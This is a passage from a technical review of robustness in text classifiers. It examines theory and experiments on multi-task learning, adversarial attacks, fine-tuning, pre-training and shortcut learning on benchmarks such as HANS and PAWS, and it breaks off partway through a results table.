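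If the training data contain no minority examples, the argument gives no reason to expect an improvement. Two classifiers could differ only on non-entailment pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The first always answers "entailment" for these pairs, and the second uses word order and gets them right. If such pairs never occur in the training source, both classifiers have the same training loss and the same expected loss on new examples from that source, so no bound on that loss can distinguish them. On the non-entailment half of HANS, the first would score 0% and the second could score 100%. Another dataset might contain the missing pattern, but it would train only the encoder and its own output layer. MNLI's output layer would still have no examples of what the pattern means for entailment.

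Baxter also proved that features learned on enough tasks are likely to suit new tasks from the same environment. But in his setting the learner gets labelled examples of each new task, whereas a stress test changes the inputs and supplies no training examples.

### Why attacks on several tasks might cancel out

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) made an argument specifically about adversarial attacks on image models. Each model performs several tasks on the same picture, such as estimating depth and naming the object at each pixel. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ of length at most $r$ to the pixel values.

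A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the loss $L$ by approximately $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the input. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.) The worst change of length $r$ points along the input gradient and raises the loss by about $r\|\nabla_x L\|$. The length of the input gradient therefore measures how vulnerable the model is to small changes.

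Now suppose the attacker wants to raise the average loss of $T$ tasks. If $g_t$ is the input gradient for task $t$, the attacker follows the average

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Expanding its squared length gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\mathbb{E}[g_s \cdot g_t]\right)$$

Assume that the gradients average to zero over the data, that they all have the same mean squared length $\sigma^2$, and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The first sum is then $T\sigma^2$. The second has $T(T-1)/2$ terms, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. So the typical (root-mean-square) length of the average gradient is

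$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}}$$

If the tasks are uncorrelated, $\rho = 0$ and the length is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so four tasks halve it. If $\rho = 0.8$, four tasks multiply the length by $\sqrt{3.4/4}$, or about 0.92, and even infinitely many would multiply it by $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. Most of the predicted protection therefore disappears when the tasks are closely related, yet those are the tasks from which Baxter's argument gives most reason to expect a benefit.

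The derivation covers an attacker who targets all the tasks at once. An attacker who cares about only one task can follow $g_1$, which averaging does not shorten. Attacks on text classifiers usually target one task. A spammer, for example, wants to change the spam label and has no reason to change the model's sentiment prediction. Training on other tasks could still make $g_1$ shorter, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

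Mao and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, they attacked all of a model's tasks at once. Under attack, the pixel-labelling score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 15.75 for a single-task model and 16.36 for one that also estimated depth and reconstructed the image. The gain is small, given that the single-task model scored 44.77 on unaltered images. The average depth error fell more clearly, from 6.81 to 5.81.

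The experiments on single-task attacks used 11 tasks from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, and paired each main task with each of the ten others. The added task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 pairings, with an average relative gain of about 10%, and improved clean performance in 70. In one of the best cases, also training on depth raised the pixel-labelling score under attack from 13.36 to 19.32 and the clean score from 43.19 to 46.30. The attack then reduced the score by 58% instead of 69%, so better clean performance doesn't account for the whole gain.

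The comparison somewhat favoured the multi-task models. For each pairing, the researchers tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 for the added task and kept whichever gave the better result under attack. The single-task baseline had no such weight to choose.

### The reply from Ghamizi and colleagues

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* with 935 models trained on combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed the benefit for attacks that limit the overall length of the change, the case the theorem covers. When the attack instead limited how much any one pixel could change, extra tasks didn't reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The gains were also unreliable when pixels could change by more than 4 levels out of 255, the limit in Mao and colleagues' 110 comparisons. With larger encoders, 80% of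 the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task.

One problem is the assumption that all gradients have the same typical length. Suppose two tasks have uncorrelated gradients of lengths 1 and 3. Their average has a typical length of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}/2$, about 1.58, so adding the second task makes the joint loss easier to attack than the first task's loss alone. Ghamizi and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much a new task can increase vulnerability. When the tasks have equal weights, this limit depends on the gradient lengths of the new task and the most vulnerable existing task, not on the number of tasks. The limit allows an increase but doesn't prove that one will happen. Their experiments are better evidence, and in the four task sequences they highlight, most of the increase in vulnerability came from pixel labelling.

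They also tested whether better task weights could restore the protection. For a model that also estimated depth, adjusting the weights reduced the relative increase in pixel-labelling error under an ordinary gradient attack from 0.86 to 0.52. Under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, the increase was 0.91 with equal weights and 0.92 with adjusted ones. The adjusted weights apparently made the gradient unreliable for the simpler attack, but the stronger attack could still find harmful changes. This casts some doubt on the 90 successes out of 110, which also involved unequal weights and an ordinary gradient attack.

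The two studies also used different scores. Mao and colleagues mainly compared performance under attack, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues mainly used the increase in error divided by the clean error. Suppose an extra task lowers a model's clean error from 0.10 to 0.08 and its error under attack from 0.60 to 0.56. The model is then more robust by the first score but less robust by the second, because the relative increase has risen from 5 to 6. The choice of score may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but not why the adjusted weights failed against Auto-PGD.

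Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* that an attack on the summed loss mostly damages the task with the largest gradient. They balanced the attack by dividing each task's gradient by that task's loss. Against a fully shared model on one indoor-scene dataset, the balanced attack worsened performance by an average of 109%, compared with 67% for the attack on the summed loss. (The figure can exceed 100% because errors can more than double.) Resistance to the summed-loss attack therefore doesn't show that a model can protect all its tasks.

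They also measured how much an attack on one task harmed the others, as a fraction of the harm to its target. For attacks on pixel labelling, this fraction rose from 0.02 with separate networks to 0.46 with a fully shared encoder. Their broader conclusion that sharing makes models more vulnerable has weaker support. On one dataset, the balanced version of an ordinary gradient attack worsened results by an average of 73% with separate networks and 89% with full sharing, but on the other the average fell from 274% to 196%.

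*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) reaches a related result for classifiers that assign several labels to one input. Using correlations between the labels improves clean accuracy but can help an attack on one label spread to others. The attacker may not need access to the target task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues degraded a hidden task in image classifiers by using the shared encoder and the visible tasks.

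### Features borrowed from another task

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) identifies a way multi-task learning can create shortcuts. Suppose a model learns to recognise both cows and types of scenery. Its encoder has to represent the background for the scenery task. If most cows in the training pictures stand in pastures, the output layer for cows can use the background too, and it will make mistakes when a cow appears on a beach.

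Their Proposition 1 describes a simple version with two tasks, whose labels $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Each label has its own relevant feature, $F_a$ or $F_b$. Unless the labels agree exactly half the time in the training distribution, the most accurate classifier for task $a$ on that distribution also gives some weight to $F_b$. Even if they do, a classifier trained on limited data will still give $F_b$ some weight because of chance patterns in the sample.

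An example shows why. Let each feature equal its own label plus standard normal noise, let both values of each label be equally common, and let the two labels agree on 90% of training examples. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that $Y_a$ is $+1$ are

$$2F_a + \log\frac{0.9e^{F_b}+0.1e^{-F_b}}{0.1e^{F_b}+0.9e^{-F_b}}$$

If $F_a = 0.3$ and $F_b = -2$, the first term is 0.6 and the second is about $-2.05$. The classifier predicts $-1$, although the task's own feature is evidence for $+1$. This prediction is the best guess as long as the labels agree 90% of the time. If the labels become independent in new data, the second term should be zero, and a classifier that still uses it will make avoidable mistakes.

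Hu and colleagues trained models on two artificial datasets in which they knew the relevant features and could change the correlation between labels. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each prediction was to every feature, then calculated the share of the total sensitivity that came from irrelevant features.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Share of gradient on irrelevant features |
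|---|---|---|---|
| Generated features, single-task | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.128 |
| Generated features, multi-task | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.246 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits, single-task | 0.981 | 0.874 | 0.261 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits, multi-task | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.328 |

The multi-task models fitted their training data slightly better, so their lower validation accuracy wasn't due to difficulty in training on two tasks. When a multi-task model had to name the right-hand digit, it relied more on pixels from the left-hand one. These results demonstrate the mechanism directly, but the researchers built the data to contain correlated labels, so the results can't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

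The proposition alone also doesn't distinguish multi-task from single-task learning. If $F_b$ predicts $Y_a$ in the training data, a single-task model that can detect $F_b$ can also lower its training loss by using it. But multi-task training forces the encoder to represent $F_b$, which makes it easier to use. In both experiments, the single-task models also relied on irrelevant features, but less than the multi-task models did.

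For text, the argument fits best when each example has several labels, as in the mental-health classifier that predicts both a condition and its severity. An MNLI pair has no paraphrase label and a QQP pair has no entailment label, so a model can't learn from correlations between the two. Training on both datasets could still strengthen the model's reliance on word overlap, because that shortcut works in both.

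### How fine-tuning can distort good features

The remaining argument concerns the step from a pre-trained encoder to a classifier. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the output layer. The paper analyses a model $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$, where the matrix $B$ represents the encoder and the vector $v$ represents the output layer.

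Every update to $B$ during fine-tuning is a combination of the training inputs, so the updates don't change $Bu$ for any direction $u$ perpendicular to all of those inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data but not those of inputs in directions the training data doesn't cover. The single output layer adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly.

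This can be worked out by hand in two dimensions. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and pre-training has found the perfect feature, $B = (1, 1)$. The only training example is the input $(1, 0)$, whose correct output is 1. Linear probing sets $v$ to 1, which gives the right answer for every input.

Fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$ and changes both $v$ and the first entry of $B$, called $b_1$. The second entry stays at 1 because the training example doesn't involve $x_2$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, and the two equations give $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The model then predicts the correct value for $(1, 0)$, but for $(0, 1)$ it predicts 0.79 instead of 1. If fine-tuning had started from the linear probe's value, $v = 1$, the error would have been zero from the start, so neither $v$ nor $B$ would have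 changed.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for models of this form. The proof assumes good pre-trained features, an output layer that starts far from the right values, and test data that include directions absent from the training data. Under these conditions, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a lower bound throughout training, even if training stops early. If the pre-trained features are poor, the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

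They then tested deep networks on ten changes of image source, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe. Average accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Same source as training | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning beat linear probing on two of the ten new sources, both of which closely replicated the original data. On one of these, CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. This fits the theory, since such test sets contain few unfamiliar directions. Measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more,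 as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear model, where features in unfamiliar directions don't move at all.

The same algebra suggests one possible benefit of multi-task learning, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. Inputs from other datasets add directions to the training data, so fewer features would stay unchanged while the rest change. Whether this helps the target task would depend on how the other tasks change those features.

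### From pictures to words

The arguments of Baxter and of Maurer and colleagues don't depend on the kind of input, so they apply to text. Their main limitation is that they cover only new examples from the training sources.

Mao and colleagues' argument weakens the most when applied to text. A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. When an attacker replaces "totally" with "fully", the word's vector jumps to another point, and a straight-line estimate based on the gradient may be badly wrong over that distance. The attacker also chooses from a short list of replacements and needs only one that changes the label. Halving the length of the gradient therefore need not halve the attack success rate, or change it at all. The theorem also assumes that all tasks share the same input and that the attacker wants to harm all of them, and neither assumption usually holds in work on text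 classifiers.

Kumar and colleagues' argument is about changes of source rather than edits, so it doesn't have this problem. It also has a close counterpart in text encoders, which store a vector for each word fragment. If a fragment never appears in the fine-tuning data, nothing in the training loss changes its vector, while the layers above it adapt to other fragments. A new source with different vocabulary, or a misspelling that produces unusual fragments, could then produce features that no longer match those layers. But a deep encoder can adapt in many other ways, so the argument is a reason to test for this mismatch in text, not evidence that it occurs.

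More recent theory tends to combine shared representations with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues proved bounds on a new task's error under attack when a simple output layer is added to an encoder trained adversarially on diverse tasks (*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, 2024). They concluded that such training helps when the new task has little data. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) gives conditions under which adversarial training on earlier tasks also lowers ordinary error on the target task, even if the classifiers for the earlier tasks are poor. In that analysis, adversarial training concentrates learning on the tasks that are easiest to classify, which makes the shared features easier to find.

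Robustness doesn't always require an adversarially trained encoder. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini et al., 2024) studies data in which the label depends on only a few directions of the input. If those directions are statistically independent of the rest, ordinary training can find them, and only the output layer needs robust training. This condition would often fail in text, since the words that determine a label tend to occur together with words that don't.

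## Experiments on pre-training and changes of source

Kumar and colleagues' theory concerns what fine-tuning does to a good pre-trained encoder. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked the more basic question of whether such an encoder helps at all when the text comes from a new source and nobody has tampered with it. They compared thirteen models on seven datasets and concluded that it does. Their results mostly support this conclusion, but do not show which feature of the pre-trained models is responsible for the improvement.

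### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues created each change of source either by splitting one dataset or by pairing two similar ones. For sentiment, they trained on short reviews by critics in SST-2 and tested on full-length reviews by IMDb users, then did the reverse. They split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product. For NLI, they trained on MNLI's telephone conversations and tested on letters and face-to-face speech.

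The remaining two datasets involve tasks other than classification. In STS-B, a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and people's. ReCoRD is a reading comprehension test based on news articles, which the researchers split by source into CNN and Daily Mail.

The simplest model counted words and ignored their order. Others used word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and either averaged these vectors or fed them to an LSTM or a ConvNet (a network that detects short word patterns). Since word2vec and GloVe also learn from unlabelled text, even these older models benefited from some transfer, but they lacked a pre-trained encoder like those of BERT, RoBERTa and three related models.

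The table shows some of the results, with the score on the training source first and the score on the new source second. The caption and news rows give correlations multiplied by 100, and the others give accuracy in per cent.

| Training source → new source | ConvNet (word2vec) | LSTM (word2vec) | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
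| SST-2 → IMDb | 85.3 → 81.0 | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Image captions → video captions | 81.8 → 62.0 | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| News headlines → news paraphrases | 67.4 → 9.8 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 89.6 → 88.6 | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

In the caption row, the LSTM lost about half of its original correlation, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the LSTM's decline as over 35%, but that figure is in points.

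The first row is better evidence, because BERT Base was only 0.8 points more accurate than the ConvNet on IMDb but 4.6 points more accurate on SST-2. Higher clean accuracy can't explain much of the SST-2 gap.

The restaurant reviews show little difference between the models, and RoBERTa's performance fell more on them than the LSTM's did. The MNLI result is also weak evidence about pre-training. BERT scored similarly across genres, with 81.4% on telephone text, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech. But the MNLI results cover only pre-trained encoders, and when Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, which has no pre-trained encoder, it also did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar genres.

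Pre-trained encoders still failed on some changes of source. RoBERTa lost 15.8 points between headlines and news paraphrases. BERT transferred well between men's and women's clothing reviews but poorly from baby clothing to music.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a sentiment classifier's low confidence could reveal that a text came from a different source than its training data. They set the confidence threshold to catch 95% of texts from other sources and measured how many reviews from the original source it flagged by mistake. The average false alarm rate was 92% for the word2vec LSTM, 43% for RoBERTa and 31% for BERT Large. RoBERTa classified text from new sources more accurately than BERT Large, but its confidence was a less reliable sign that a text came from a new source.

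They drew three further conclusions:

- Larger models didn't narrow the gap between sources. From SST-2 to IMDb, BERT Large lost 5.3 points and BERT Base 4.4, although the larger model remained slightly more accurate on IMDb.
- Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could widen the gap.
- More varied pre-training data helped. The evidence for this was that RoBERTa, which had more pre-training data, was more robust than BERT Large.

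### When the new source is simply harder

A fall in accuracy on a new source may only mean that its texts are harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two explanations. Let $a_{ST}$ be the accuracy of a model trained on source $S$ and tested on source $T$. Then

$$\underbrace{a_{SS}-a_{ST}}_{\text{source drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{a_{TT}-a_{ST}}_{\text{target drop}} \;+\; (a_{SS}-a_{TT})$$

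Most papers report the source drop. The target drop compares the model with one trained on the new source, so it measures the accuracy lost by training on a different source. The last term is the difference in difficulty between the two sources.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained on both sides of most pairs, so we can calculate the target drop from their figures. BERT Base lost 17.1 points from headlines to news paraphrases, but a BERT Base trained on the paraphrases scored only 78.8. The target drop is therefore 8.9 points, about half of the apparent loss. In the caption row, an LSTM trained on video captions scored 85.9, so the LSTM's target drop is 47.6 points, larger than its source drop of 37.4. BERT's target drop in that row is only 2.9 points, which strengthens the case for pre-training.

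The evidence that distillation reduces robustness is weaker once target drops are considered. DistilBERT, the distilled version of BERT, lost 10.2 points from CNN to Daily Mail articles, while BERT Base lost 6.6. But DistilBERT also did poorly on Daily Mail articles after training on them, and its target drop was 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for BERT Base. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the CNN and Daily Mail articles differed in difficulty. On MNLI, DistilBERT lost somewhat more than BERT, but on restaurant reviews it gained more than BERT when moving from American to other cuisines.

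*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found almost no difference between BERT and DistilBERT when both were trained to label moral attitudes in tweets and then tested on Reddit comments. BERT's score fell from 0.768 to 0.624 and DistilBERT's from 0.772 to 0.623. When DistilBERT was trained on Reddit comments and tested on tweets, it lost just 0.015, so the choice of training source mattered far more than distillation.

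### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. They compared ten models of the same types and found that pre-trained Transformers were less robust to "noisy data" than LSTMs and some simpler models.

They added noise by flipping 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb, then tested the trained models on unaltered reviews from the same dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues had changed the test text and kept the training labels. The two findings don't conflict, because an encoder could adapt well to a new source and still learn badly from mislabelled reviews.

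Mishra and colleagues also scored models by how little their accuracy changed as more labels were flipped, which can favour a less accurate model. For the steps up to 50% flipped labels, the score divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy. As that share rose from 0% to 30%, the best accuracy of a model that averages word2vec vectors fell from 80.76% to 80.53%. Ignoring the sign, that step contributes $30/0.23$, or about 130, to the model's score. RoBERTa's best accuracy fell from 94.85% to 88.65%, which contributes about 5, although RoBERTa was still about eight percentage points more accurate with 30% of labels flipped.

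Their results aren't all so favourable to RoBERTa. In a second set of figures, RoBERTa scored 69.8% with 30% of labels flipped, against 82.9% for the word2vec LSTM. With 70% flipped, which is equivalent to 30% wrong labels once "positive" and "negative" are swapped, RoBERTa scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. BERT Base's best result at that level was 83.1%.

RoBERTa doesn't seem to have memorised the wrong labels. With half the IMDb labels flipped, its training and validation accuracy were almost identical, whereas the word2vec ConvNet's training accuracy was 50 points above its validation accuracy, a clear sign of memorising. Fine-tuning runs that failed to learn anything would better explain RoBERTa's erratic scores. The study is reasonable evidence that large pre-trained encoders can be unreliable when many labels are wrong, but it provides no evidence about the effect of a change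 of source.

### What a comparison of finished models can show

BERT differs from an LSTM in architecture, size and pre-training, and usually in clean accuracy too. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test a Transformer of BERT's size without pre-training, so their experiment can't show how much pre-training contributed by itself. It supports the narrower claim that a pre-trained Transformer was usually a better choice for a new source than the older models. They did rule out the amount of text alone as an explanation, because GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and BERT from about 3 billion.

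Differences in clean accuracy are easier to correct for. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found that many models follow a consistent trend relating accuracy on familiar and new sources, so researchers can check whether a model does better on a new source than the trend predicts. But this correction can mislead when models have different training data. For image models, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found that an apparent advantage of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, disappeared when the prediction used several familiar test sets instead of one. Text encoders have the same problem, because a source that is absent from the fine-tuning data may have appeared in pre-training.

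### Size

Calderon and colleagues tested the claim about size more thoroughly. They ran over 14,000 changes of source with 21 models. Because they used every source for both training and testing, the average source and target drops are equal, and differences in difficulty between sources cancel out. Within a model family, larger fine-tuned models were more accurate on both familiar and new sources and usually had smaller drops, particularly in classification.

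For RoBERTa, the average scores were as follows:

| Task and model | Familiar source | New source | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, base | 95.1 | 91.7 | 3.5 |
| Sentiment, large | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 |
| NLI, base | 85.8 | 83.1 | 2.6 |
| NLI, large | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 |

The drops shrink as models get larger, though only slightly for sentiment. This is better evidence than the few BERT and ALBERT comparisons from 2020, so the earlier finding no longer holds as a general rule. *DACTYL* (2025) likewise reports that larger classifiers were better at detecting machine-written text from new sources. But *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that ordinary classifiers gained little from extra size under a change of source, while classifiers that model the text itself improved with size on a dataset of online comments.

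### Pre-training data

The claim about varied data has less support, because RoBERTa differs from BERT Large in its training procedure as well as its data, and its advantage doesn't extend to every source. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on one of four sources (IMDb, Amazon, hotel reviews or tweets) and tested them on the other three, repeating each run with eight random seeds. RoBERTa did better in eight of the twelve transfers, but when trained on reviews and tested on tweets, it averaged 68.1 against 69.9 for BERT, and its source drop was 27.1 points against 24.0.

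Tweets were also harder for models trained on them, but RoBERTa's target drop still comes to 17.5 points, compared with 12.7 for BERT. Harkare and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's greater capacity lets it exploit shortcuts specific to reviews. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't isolate capacity, because the two encoders also differ in pre-training.

*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (Estève, Servan and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of varied pre-training text while holding almost everything else fixed. The researchers pre-trained pairs of French models using ModernBERT, a recent encoder design, with the same computing budget and similar amounts of text. One model in each pair learned from text chosen for its varied vocabulary and the other from a random sample. After full fine-tuning, neither kind of model was clearly better. When the researchers froze the encoders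 and trained only the output layers, variety helped on two of the six tasks. With about 150 million words of pre-training text, the model trained on varied text scored 61.5 on one language-understanding task, and the model trained on the random sample scored 51.9.

This suggests that varied text produced better features for some tasks and that fine-tuning removed this advantage. But each test set came from the same source as its training data. The 2020 claim that varied pre-training data helps on new sources therefore remains plausible but lacks a controlled test.

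### Recent encoders and small language models

Newer encoders still lose accuracy on new sources. The original ModernBERT was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than BERT. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), it was the best of six fine-tuned encoders on a clinical dataset, with 72% accuracy on a binary task. On a second clinical dataset, its accuracy was about 55%, not far above guessing if the two labels are equally common.

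Sources also change over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on text up to a given date and tested them on later text. In one task, the models predicted star ratings for Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. On later reviews, error rose by up to 0.128 for recurrent networks that read RoBERTa's frozen word vectors in sequence, but by only 0.043 for a frozen DeBERTa-v3 encoder with a small output network. All the pre-trained encoders were frozen, so the results don't show how fully fine-tuned encoders perform on later text.

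However, the frozen encoders started with so much more error that they were still worse on later reviews. The recurrent networks' average error on those reviews rose to about 0.82. Even the lowest starting error of any frozen encoder (0.806) plus the smallest loss comes to about 0.85. Stability also depended on the task. When the models sorted scientific abstracts by subject, DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points and most others lost about 3.

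*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Italian medical tasks. Fine-tuning improved their results on six datasets absent from training, but by much less than on familiar datasets. A model with 32 billion parameters, given four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning on those tasks, did better overall than the small models. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found that fine-tuned GPT-2 models stayed accurate when the wording of the prompt changed, but the study used only IMDb reviews.

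Fine-tuning may tie a model to its training source. In Calderon et al. (2023), the best fine-tuned sentiment model scored 95.5 on familiar sources and 91.7 on new ones, while GPT-4, with four examples from the training source in its prompt, scored 95.2 and 94.7. Freezing RoBERTa's token embeddings during fine-tuning raised its sentiment score on new sources by half a point and reduced its worst source drop from 14.2 points to 10.0. This fits the idea that fine-tuning distorts useful features, although the same change made the worst drops in NLI slightly larger.

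## Experiments on known shortcuts

Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT with older kinds of network, so architecture and pre-training changed together. Tu and colleagues separated the two by also training a copy of BERT from random weights. They tested on challenge sets instead of text from new sources, using HANS for NLI models trained on MNLI and PAWS for paraphrase models trained on QQP. They then tested whether multi-task learning makes a classifier rely less on words the two sentences share, and tried to find out why.

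### Pre-training alone

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training).

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
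| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training helped a lot on HANS. BERT without pre-training scored the same as guessing, and larger encoders and those pre-trained on more text did better than pre-trained BERT.

Pre-training helped little on PAWS. Every model scored below 50%, although a classifier that never predicted "paraphrase" would get about 69%. BERT without pre-training even scored higher than pre-trained BERT Base, but probably not because it handled word order better. It made nearly twice as many mistakes on ordinary QQP pairs, and extra random mistakes raise a score that is far below 50%.

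### Learning from the exceptions

Tu and colleagues suspected that the HANS improvement came from MNLI itself. Its 727 minority examples (non-entailment pairs with full word overlap) resemble the difficult half of HANS. Perhaps only a pre-trained encoder can learn from so few examples.

To test this, they removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those where the largest share of hypothesis words also occurred in the premise. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more pairs. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models were close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa Large did slightly better than the others.

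This is good evidence that pre-trained models depend on exceptions in the training data. But 6.4% is many thousands of pairs, far more than 727, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

The number of useful exceptions is also uncertain. McCoy and colleagues, who built HANS, found only 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, against 2,158 that support it. They noted that 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could get these pairs right without learning anything about word order if it used a second shortcut and answered "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears.

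Tu and colleagues counted 247 minority examples in QQP, yet pre-training helped little on PAWS. They proposed that PAWS needs more examples. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. A typical PAWS pair contrasts "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" with the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. HANS also has an advantage in this comparison because its training and test pairs come from the same 30 templates.

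### Why longer fine-tuning helps

Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs (passes through the training data), but Tu and colleagues trained it for 20. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Their BERT Base averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% for the one McCoy and colleagues originally tested.

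The reason lies in how the training loss adds up. If minority examples make up a share $p$ of the data, the average loss is

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{typical}} + p\,L_{\text{minority}}$$

For MNLI's 727 pairs, $p$ is about 0.002. Suppose the classifier follows the shortcut and has an average loss of 3 on the minority examples, so that they contribute 0.006 to $L$. While the typical examples have an average loss of 0.5, the minority examples account for about 1% of $L$, and training mostly improves the typical ones. Once the typical loss has fallen to 0.005, the minority examples account for more than half of $L$, and further training can reduce $L$ substantially only by fitting them.

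The measurements fit this account. Training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off at around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs. The common practice of stopping when ordinary validation accuracy no longer improves would therefore end training while the classifier was still learning the exceptions.

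### Adding other datasets

If the training data has too few exceptions to a shortcut, multi-task learning might help the model learn more from each one, as the sample-complexity theory suggests. Tu and colleagues trained one model on a target dataset and several auxiliary datasets.

- For MNLI, the auxiliary datasets were SNLI, QQP and 60,000 PAWS pairs.
- For QQP, they were MNLI, SNLI and the 30,000 HANS pairs.

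The model therefore trained on the challenge set for the other task, but never on the one for its target task. The researchers again ran five seeds and used t-tests to compare the averages. A t-test estimates the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the two methods were equally good, and they required that probability to be below 0.001.

| Encoder and test set | Single-task | Multi-task | Change |
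|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 84.5 | 83.7 | −0.8 |
| BERT, HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 | +5.7 |
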